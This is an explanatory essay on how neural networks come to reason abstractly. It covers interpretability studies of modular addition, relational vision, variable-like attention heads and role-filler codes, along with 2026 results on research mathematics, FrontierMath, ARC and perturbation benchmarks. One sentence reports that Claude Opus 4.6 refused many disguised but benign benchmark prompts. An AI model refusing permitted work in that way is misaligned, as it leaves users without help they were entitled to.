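*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* turns this idea into a definition. A program H is an abstraction of a network L if, for every intervention i in some chosen set,

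τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the program, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the program's variables. Intervening on the network and translating its resulting state gives the same values as applying the translated intervention to the program. Researchers test a sample of interventions and report how often the two results match.

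### Addition by rotation

The most thoroughly analyzed case is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. XOR is the same operation with a modulus of 2. As in XOR, knowing only one input doesn't help predict the answer, because all 113 answers remain equally likely.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a separate input unit for each number. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

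Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It recodes each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Addition has become rotation, and a full turn brings the angle back to its starting point, just as counting to 113 brings the total back to 0. The network then scores every possible answer c by

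cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

A 12-hour clock makes a smaller example. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 becomes 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866.

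These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is where 9 + 5 should end up. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.866, and the answer 8 gets −1.

With 113 numbers, a single rotation would give the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five rotations, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. The near misses are different numbers for each k, so no wrong answer scores close to 1 on all five. If all five rotations counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

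To test whether the network relies on the waves found in its weights, Nanda and colleagues removed the five key frequencies from its output, and performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything except those frequencies, the error fell by 70 percent. The rest of the output was evidently noise, some of it probably left over from memorising.

They then used the five frequencies to follow the network through training:

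- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the frequencies that it would finally rely on.
- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy on new pairs stayed low. But removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to performance on the training pairs, so the network was gradually coming to depend on rotation.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

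The main cause seems to be weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Rotation needs smaller weights than storing thousands of answers, so weight decay favours rotation. The networks never generalised without weight decay or something with a similar effect. There was no delay when the networks had enough training pairs.

A network can therefore contain a general method and still fail a test of generalisation, because memorised answers interfere. A network that fails after short training may still contain such a method. This doesn't explain the failure of Marcus's copying networks, in which training never changed the weights from the unused input.

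*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That description is fair for combinations of the 113 numbers, but the network learned each number's angle separately, and a 114th would need a new input unit with untrained weights. In Marcus's terms, the network generalises inside its training space but not outside it.

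Later work has found related, but not always identical, methods in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other operations, such as applying one reordering of a list after another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms, and proposes one abstract algorithm that would cover them.

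### Objects first, then relations

Vision transformers trained on captioned photographs can learn to judge whether objects are the same, even in unfamiliar pictures. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how these networks do it. The researchers trained them further on two tasks, using objects with 16 shapes and 16 colours. In one task, the network judged whether two objects were identical. In the other, it saw two pairs of objects and judged whether both pairs showed the same relation (identical or different), as in the table above. The best networks scored at least 97 percent on both tasks.

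Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own mixing weights. In the network that Lepori and colleagues studied most closely, the heads processed objects in an order that nobody had built in. In the first half of the network, they mainly mixed information among patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects of a pair then peaked, and in the task with two pairs, attention between the pairs peaked after that.

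Interventions supported this account. In the early layers, Lepori and colleagues could replace the code for an object's colour without disturbing its shape, or the reverse, and the network's answer changed as if the object itself had changed. From the fifth layer on, these replacements no longer worked, presumably because the network had already compared the objects. At the fifth layer, however, adding one fixed set of numbers to the code for any matching pair made the network treat the pair as different. A probe could still read whether each pair matched in every later layer, but changing that information there rarely changed the answer, because the network had stopped using it.

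To find out how abstract the comparison was, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with codes that no real object had produced. If the network compared codes purely by whether they matched, any two identical codes should have led to "same". The comparison worked well on sums of two familiar codes and fairly well on blends of them. It mostly failed on codes drawn at random from the familiar range of values, and failed completely on arbitrary random numbers. The network had learned more than a list of objects, but its comparison depended on codes resembling familiar ones. No picture would ever produce the arbitrary codes, so failing on them has no practical effect, but a picture of a very unfamiliar object might well produce a code somewhere between those and the familiar ones.

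Several networks with other kinds of pretraining, or none, didn't show the two stages clearly, so Lepori and colleagues tried to induce the stages in networks that started from random weights. One addition to the training rewarded separate codes for shape and colour, and another rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

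| Addition to training | Are two objects the same? | Do two pairs agree? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Separate codes for shape and colour | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Attention within objects, then between them | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 94.1 |

Either addition was enough for the easier task, but the harder one needed both. A network can therefore fail a relational task because it represents objects poorly, compares them poorly, or both, and fixing one weakness may have no visible effect until the other is fixed. Even with both additions, accuracy dropped to 77.4 percent on combinations of shape and colour absent from training.

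### Variables in language models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for variables in 13 publicly available models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The models' main task was to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, made of randomly chosen tokens (words or word fragments). For example, given two ABA sequences, "cat dog cat" and "pen hat pen", followed by "sun cup", a model should answer "sun". Because the tokens are arbitrary, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama-3.1 70B, the model they examined in most detail, was right 95 percent of the time.

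Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head do the work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one with its role. In "cat dog cat" the last token repeats the first, so it gets the role A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the finished examples to predict the role that comes next.
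3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that has that role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

A computer program does much the same when it works out which variable it needs and then looks up the variable's value.

To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, shown with one example each:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
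| cat dog cat, sun cup | ABA | sun |
| dog cat cat, cup sun | ABB | sun |

The examples end in the same token, "cat", and both prompts have the same answer. The researchers then copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carried only the token, copying its output would make no difference. If it carried the role, the copy should push the model towards "cup", which would complete an ABB pattern in the first prompt but is not the answer to either original prompt. The heads that produced this effect were in the expected layers and at the expected positions.

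Switching off the strongest heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers switched off heads at random, they had to switch off nearly all of them to have the same effect. A probe trained to read the rule from one set of tokens was over 98 percent accurate on entirely different tokens.

All the models except the GPT-2 ones did almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in two other tasks, letter-string analogies and verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. However, the heads that mattered for verbal analogies were often different from those that mattered for the other tasks. If the model has a general procedure, it seems to have several copies for different material.

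*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports a similar intervention on arithmetic word problems. The researchers switched off a group of heads that they believed planned the calculation. In 91 percent of the resulting failures, the model read the problem correctly but then chose the wrong operations or left some out. When they switched off the same number of random heads, the figure was 10 percent, and the model instead misread problems or made arithmetic slips. This shows that the heads specialise in one stage of the work, but not whether they apply general rules or rely on a stock of familiar problem types.

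### The effect of training data

Yang and colleagues studied models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, so it was unclear why these heads had developed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. (Webb also worked on the earlier study.) To test for a variable, they averaged the network's internal state at the end of an ABA example over many prompts, did the same for ABB, and added the difference between the two averages to the state in a new prompt. The flip rate is how often this makes the network give the other rule's answer.

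The variety of the training data had a large effect:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 2 rules, 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 different tokens | 5% |
| 2 rules, 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |
| 10 rules, 100 different tokens | 95% |

The network with 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctly when its flip rate was only 5 percent, so high accuracy didn't require a variable. In another experiment, every token appeared only as A or only as B during training. Accuracy on new prompts that kept these roles was nearly perfect, but the flip rate was close to zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained on 100 tokens failed and those trained on much larger vocabularies did well, a difference that hadn't shown up in accuracy on familiar material. With very long training, some of the networks with small vocabularies developed the variable,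 much as in modular addition.

Architecture had little effect on flip rates. They stayed at 90 to 100 percent when Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols, including the dot products that compare tokens. Even a network with no attention reached 100 percent, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Building in a way to compare tokens may therefore shorten training without being necessary, at least for this task.

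The replication is incomplete because the small networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They kept the two candidate tokens in separate parts of the final state and rotated the right one into the part that determines the output, instead of looking up a variable. Li and Webb suggest that more varied rules might produce the missing heads, but haven't tested this. A separate paper, *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), reports an abstraction head in models with only two layers.

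Architecture can affect which solution a network finds. Grant et al. (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks developed graded variables for number, while shallow transformers solved the task very differently. A recurrent network can update a count as it carries its state forward, whereas a shallow transformer has to recompute the count from the whole sequence.

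### Exact symbols or approximate ones

Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that networks treat "John as lover" and "John as loved" as unrelated. To solve this, Smolensky proposed in 1990 multiplying a code for each item (the filler) by a code for its role and adding the products. Suppose "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). "Cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) + (0, 5) = (2, 5), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2). Each animal keeps the same code in both roles, but the two sentences get different codes.

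Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like it without being designed to. They fitted the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to a network's internal codes, where f is a filler, r is its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. Then they gave the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of the real code.

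In ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the substitute gave the right list at least 99.98 percent of the time when a letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It did very badly when every letter had the same role, so a code that ignored order wouldn't have worked. It also did worse when a letter's neighbours defined its role, even though that scheme had 729 roles instead of 21, so the good fit wasn't just due to having more numbers to adjust.

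McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models. They could edit the code for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted only to sentences where "scientist" was not the subject also worked on sentences where it was. The code for a word carries over from one role to another, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked.

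Yang and colleagues argue that their findings count against both the view that language models merely imitate statistical patterns and the opposing view that symbol processing has to be innate. They also see some support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the networks acquired abstract reasoning by developing a form of symbol processing. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) shows that transformers can in principle run any symbolic program, but does not establish whether training would produce one.

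The same experiments provide some evidence that this is an approximation, since the heads that carry roles also carry traces of the particular tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements an approximate version of the three stages, and suggested that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The later version leaves the question open. People also reason better about some subjects than others, so approximate symbols would make the models less like a computer program but no less like people.

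The disagreement matters most for long arguments and unfamiliar material. If a variable keeps a trace of its content, the trace could distort the next step. The visual networks' failure on random codes shows that such a limit can occur. But a small trace might be harmless if later layers don't use it. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the traces grow as the material becomes less familiar, and whether removing them prevents errors. The experiments described here don't do that, so they establish that networks can learn reusable variables, but not how reliable those variables are.

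### What the methods can miss

Most of these analyses begin with a guess. McCoy and colleagues had to propose a set of roles before they could fit the formula, and Yang and colleagues had three kinds of head in mind before they designed the prompts. If a network did something nobody had thought of, researchers using these methods could easily miss it. A successful fit can also mislead them. A formula that reproduces the network's behaviour must include the information the network uses, but as McCoy and colleagues point out, it may also include distinctions the network doesn't make.

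The search for a variable can also be too flexible. To find the codes for colour and shape, Lepori and colleagues used a program that searches for the part of the network's state where replacements have the predicted effect. Critics have objected that such a search, if misused, can find a part that gives the right results but doesn't reflect how the network normally works. Lepori and colleagues ran a control experiment to guard against this.

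More than one program may fit the same system. In the example with two pairs, one program computes a verdict on each pair and then compares them. Another computes a verdict on pair 1 and computes the final answer directly from all four items. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows that each can be translated exactly into the other, because the verdict on pair 1 and the final answer together determine the verdict on pair 2. Whether a system "contains" a variable for pair 2 therefore depends partly on which interventions count as natural.

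The choice of inputs also limits the conclusions. Yang and colleagues located their heads using only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so their analysis explains the model's successes but not the 5 percent of prompts it failed. Interchange interventions also use only states that real inputs have produced. A network could match a program under every intervention tested and still behave differently on an input unlike any in the test.

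## Current systems on abstract problems

Yang and colleagues looked for variables in language models whose task was to continue patterns such as ABA. In 2026, larger models of the same general kind settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### New theorems

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. The fluid in the proof starts at rest. A smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but nearly cancel, and the remainder is the smooth force. Quanta Magazine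 reported that the proof has also passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. About 10,000 copies ran at once as agents, each able to take many actions in a row without waiting for a person. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, roughly as much text as a million novels.

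People steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. Once the agents had the proof, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

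Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same family of problems, relying more on people. According to Scientific American, they used an approach devised by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and spent about a year working through the possibilities with Anthropic's language models. In August they proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before it was released.

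Some results took much less computing. In August 2026, an internal version of Astra produced ten new results in mathematics (eWeek, *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). In one of them, it constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's cube, and it is sofic if reshufflings of a finite list can imitate any finite part of it as closely as desired. Mathematicians had wondered whether every group was sofic. The tokens for all ten results would have cost about $2,000. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites another recent advance, a Lean formalisation by Alpöge of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

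Abstract reasoning here means reasoning that holds regardless of the particular items involved, as a proof about all groups or all prime numbers must. Systems built on neural networks have produced such proofs, so the claim that they cannot reason abstractly is false. The proofs don't show how often these systems succeed or how much the network contributed.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* contains 43 research-level problems with known answers, and two of the problems are public. A typical problem in the wider FrontierMath collection takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can run Python code and must submit a final value, not a proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 percent for that model, or 40 of the 41 private problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a run by Epoch AI on 29 September 2026 in which a later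 model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100 percent.

OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to part of it, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tested this on an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, and an earlier version of Tier 4. The model solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 that it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and memorising would predict the opposite pattern. Errors in the answers were a bigger problem, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven.

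Models do far worse on problems that nobody has solved, at least on a modest budget. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each system had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. Part of the difficulty is formalising a proof, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* treats as almost a separate project from finding one, so a model could have had the right idea and still scored nothing.

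### ARC

The ARC puzzles test whether a solver can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape with a hole turns red. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays short games without instructions and has to discover what each control does and what counts as winning.

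*ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, a report from the foundation that runs the tests, states that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the first version. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the second version, and at least two of them solved it. The table shows some of the model scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, as percentages.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
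|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

A year earlier, the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition had scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The scores for GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small show that a model can be good at finding a rule in given examples but very poor at discovering one by exploring. The leading models closed that gap in less than eight weeks.

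ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player takes, as a measure of how much experience the player needs to learn a game. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, but it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and closed and follow fixed rules. Developers can also train models on puzzles of a similar style, in which case a high score partly reflects practice.

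### How the models learned to do this

Current systems are first pretrained on text, most of which was written by people who had already recoded the world into words and symbols. For example, if a proof begins "Let n be even, so n = 2", the next symbol is probably "k" or some other letter, and a model can learn this from the frequencies of nearby words. A network given only numbers labelled "even" or "odd" would have to discover divisibility by itself. In Clark and Thornton's terms, the text already contains the recodings that turn a type-2 problem into a type-1 problem.

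Next, the model uses chain of thought to produce recodings of its own. Take the puzzle "Ann is three times as old as Bob, and in ten years she will be twice as old as him." A model can write

a = 3b

a + 10 = 2(b + 10)

and then replace a with 3b to get 3b + 10 = 2b + 20, so Bob is 10 and Ann is 30. After the first two lines the model no longer needs the story, much as the output unit in the XOR network no longer needs the original inputs.

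The leading models also invent notation for tasks that don't come with any. While playing one of the ARC games, Astra kept notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stood for coloured parts of a mechanism. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

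Imitating human text doesn't by itself make a model good at choosing its next step. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its reasoning models learn in this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and notice mistakes, but gives few details. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and each solution i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then moves the weights in the direction

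Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log pᵢ,

where r̄ is the average reward and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to solution i. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right solution gets a factor of 0.75, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even with 64 attempts, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each would solve the problem at least once only 6 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces now and then, so it depends heavily on pretraining. The parity experiments that combined reinforcement learning with a few worked examples also needed the model to produce such reasoning occasionally.

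A large search can also make use of rare successes. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of being correct and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Someone then has to find it among thousands of failures, some of them very plausible. A proof checker such as Lean can do this automatically if the model has written its proof in the checker's language and stated the right theorem. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean work came after the discovery, according to OpenAI, so the checker's known contribution was to confirm the proof. The agents also exchanged results, so their attempts were not independent.

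Gary Marcus, whose small networks had failed to copy a final digit, welcomed the August results but warned that they don't prove a universal ability to reason about science. His warning seems fair, because checkable answers are much easier to find in mathematics than in most subjects. A quick program can't determine whether a theory of inflation or an interpretation of a treaty is right, for example.

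### Which premises fail

The first two premises of the original argument were that sensory input contains many weak cues and that networks can learn to combine them. These results don't count against either premise. The third was that surface cues don't show the relations that abstract tasks depend on. This is still true of a random string of bits labelled odd or even, but it is much less true of text, where people have named the relations and written down how to use them.

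The fourth premise, that a set of examples fits many different relations, is also still true. But a textbook makes clear which relation is intended. It defines an even number, applies the definition and explains why a tempting alternative is wrong. The unstated assumption that a network gets only examples of questions and answers is false for today's models, which have read instructions and worked solutions and have had feedback on an enormous number of their own attempts.

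A narrower claim remains, that a network will not learn to reason abstractly from raw examples alone. The mathematical results barely test this claim, because none of the systems that produced them learned that way. The results also do little to test Harnad's suspicion that reasoning would benefit from a link to the senses, because many leading models train on images as well as text.

### Altered problems

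A model trained on most of the internet may have been trained on the test questions too. Researchers check for memorization by changing a familiar problem in a way that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the model's score falls. For example, a problem might say that a farmer picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, then add that five of Tuesday's apples are small. The total is still 70, but a model that has learned to use every number in a question may subtract the five.

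*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) summarises these tests, many of which started from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic generated new versions of the problems from templates and found that adding one irrelevant clause could cut a model's accuracy by up to 65 percent. Another test reordered independent premises, which cut accuracy on deductive problems by more than 30 percent. Those results were good evidence that the models of the time relied on familiar wording, but they are too old to show whether the models of late 2026 do.

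In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They disguised each problem in 13 ways without changing its content. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, wrote the text in a zigzag, or alternated its words with those of a second problem. The prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, which lowered its score but isn't evidence about its reasoning. The five open models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54 percent. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing, so some of these failures may come from the work of decoding rather than the mathematics.

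Another experiment by Golikov and colleagues used undisguised problems. The model had to solve several unrelated ones in a row, and only its answer to the last one was scored. If models handled symbols exactly, the earlier problems should have made no difference. All the open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate, while the commercial ones were less affected. They attribute this to attention. The mixing weights at each step add up to 1, so any weight given to the working for an old problem is unavailable for the current one. One would expect this decline from the approximate symbols that Smolensky described, in which the representation of each part depends partly on its context.

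Models seem to have more trouble with distractions than with disguised problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam, leaving the correct answer and the worked solution unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, whether or not the model reasoned at length by default. Models without a reasoning mode tended to settle on one wrong answer, while models with a reasoning mode wavered between answers. If anything, the models rated the altered questions as slightly easier. The red herrings were not marked as irrelevant, whereas in the AIME test the prompt included an instruction to ignore the second problem.

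Kelly and colleagues tested the newest models of any of these studies. Their benchmark has 136 families of four easy questions, and the questions in a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The models answered without tools such as a calculator or search engine. The best five of the 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best five averaged 85.8 percent by this measure, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

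That gap, which might suggest fragile reasoning, is smaller than independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The test included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

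A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model memorised the answers. A model that had only stored the original answers should fail almost completely when the numbers change, whereas a drop of 12 points suggests a method that works but is easily misled. Exam candidates may also reasonably assume that a fact in the question is there to be used. The benchmarks are flawed too. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) cites a review that found 42 percent of the 50 most suspect-looking GSM8K questions to be invalid.

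A model that gives the same answer after a step in its derivation is altered is not necessarily reasoning. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) studied models trained to write out their intermediate state at different intervals, then altered operations in the derivation. A model that works from its steps should follow the altered step to a different answer. Models trained to write their state less often were more likely to keep giving the original answer. The paper checked whether they had skipped the altered step or silently corrected it, and neither explanation fitted. The models had apparently recognised the problem and answered from memory of similar ones.

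The new mathematics is the best evidence against the charge of memorising. The agents could read everything published about fluids, but none of it contained the proof. They may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do, which is different from recalling a solution.

### The network or a hybrid

Defenders of symbolic AI can fairly claim some credit for this success. Algebra, Python and Lean are symbol systems in the traditional sense, because their rules depend only on the form of the symbols. In 1988, Smolensky imagined a network that would write a proof by proposing steps intuitively and checking them with rules. OpenAI's agents and Lean did something similar together. On this view, the network supplies good guesses, and the written symbols and the checker turn them into reasoning.

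Some systems fit the description closely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which can have a second program build a working simulation of a game and test it against what has happened so far. In July 2026 Tycho scored 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easier than the private ones, though ARC Prize didn't verify the score. GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

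Testing the hybrid view means seeing how well models reason without added components such as a proof checker. By 2025, models could already do difficult mathematics without one. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Stanford HAI notes that it worked entirely in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Human graders marked the proofs afterwards.

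GPT-6 Astra still did well at the ARC games when it couldn't run code. The foundation tested it this way in two setups. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning effort. In the other, OpenAI's software preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and its best score was 99.9 percent. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 percent with this better memory, compared with 35.2 percent with notes alone.

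Minsky had blamed networks' weakness at abstraction on a lack of short-term memory, and here changing the memory mattered more than changing the amount of reasoning. But setting reasoning to "none" doesn't completely isolate the network, because a game lasts many turns and the model can build on its earlier moves instead of having to solve the whole game in one pass.

Subramani, in a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and had GPT-6 Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer newly written questions in a single word, without writing out any reasoning first. One question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain city's airport was named after the inventor, and each version of the question described that city less directly than the last. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

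| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Each extra description adds a fact that the model must look up before it can reach the next one. Accuracy falls as the chain grows, as one would expect if the network works through the steps internally and can do only a limited number. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Both models failed every time on a coded message that they had to decipher from one example.

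The test was informal and had 24 questions, and a model might sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through some of the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats Astra's use of this design as a rumour. Looping would give the network more steps before it writes anything, and a looped transformer is still a neural network.

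So abstract reasoning requires neither a checker nor the ability to run code. The networks can take a few steps without writing them down, but nobody has shown one producing a long proof that way. It is debatable whether written steps count as something outside the network, since the same network writes and reads them. People who solve an equation on paper get credit for solving it, even though they are using algebra they didn't invent. The case for calling the system a hybrid is strongest for the Navier–Stokes proof, where agents had code, an archive of human mathematics and people who redirected them, and weakest for the one-word answers.

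### Learning without human text

Testing a finished model without tools doesn't show that a network could have learned to reason without them, because the model was trained on text full of human symbols and with rewards from automatic checkers. Some much smaller systems are more relevant to that narrower claim.

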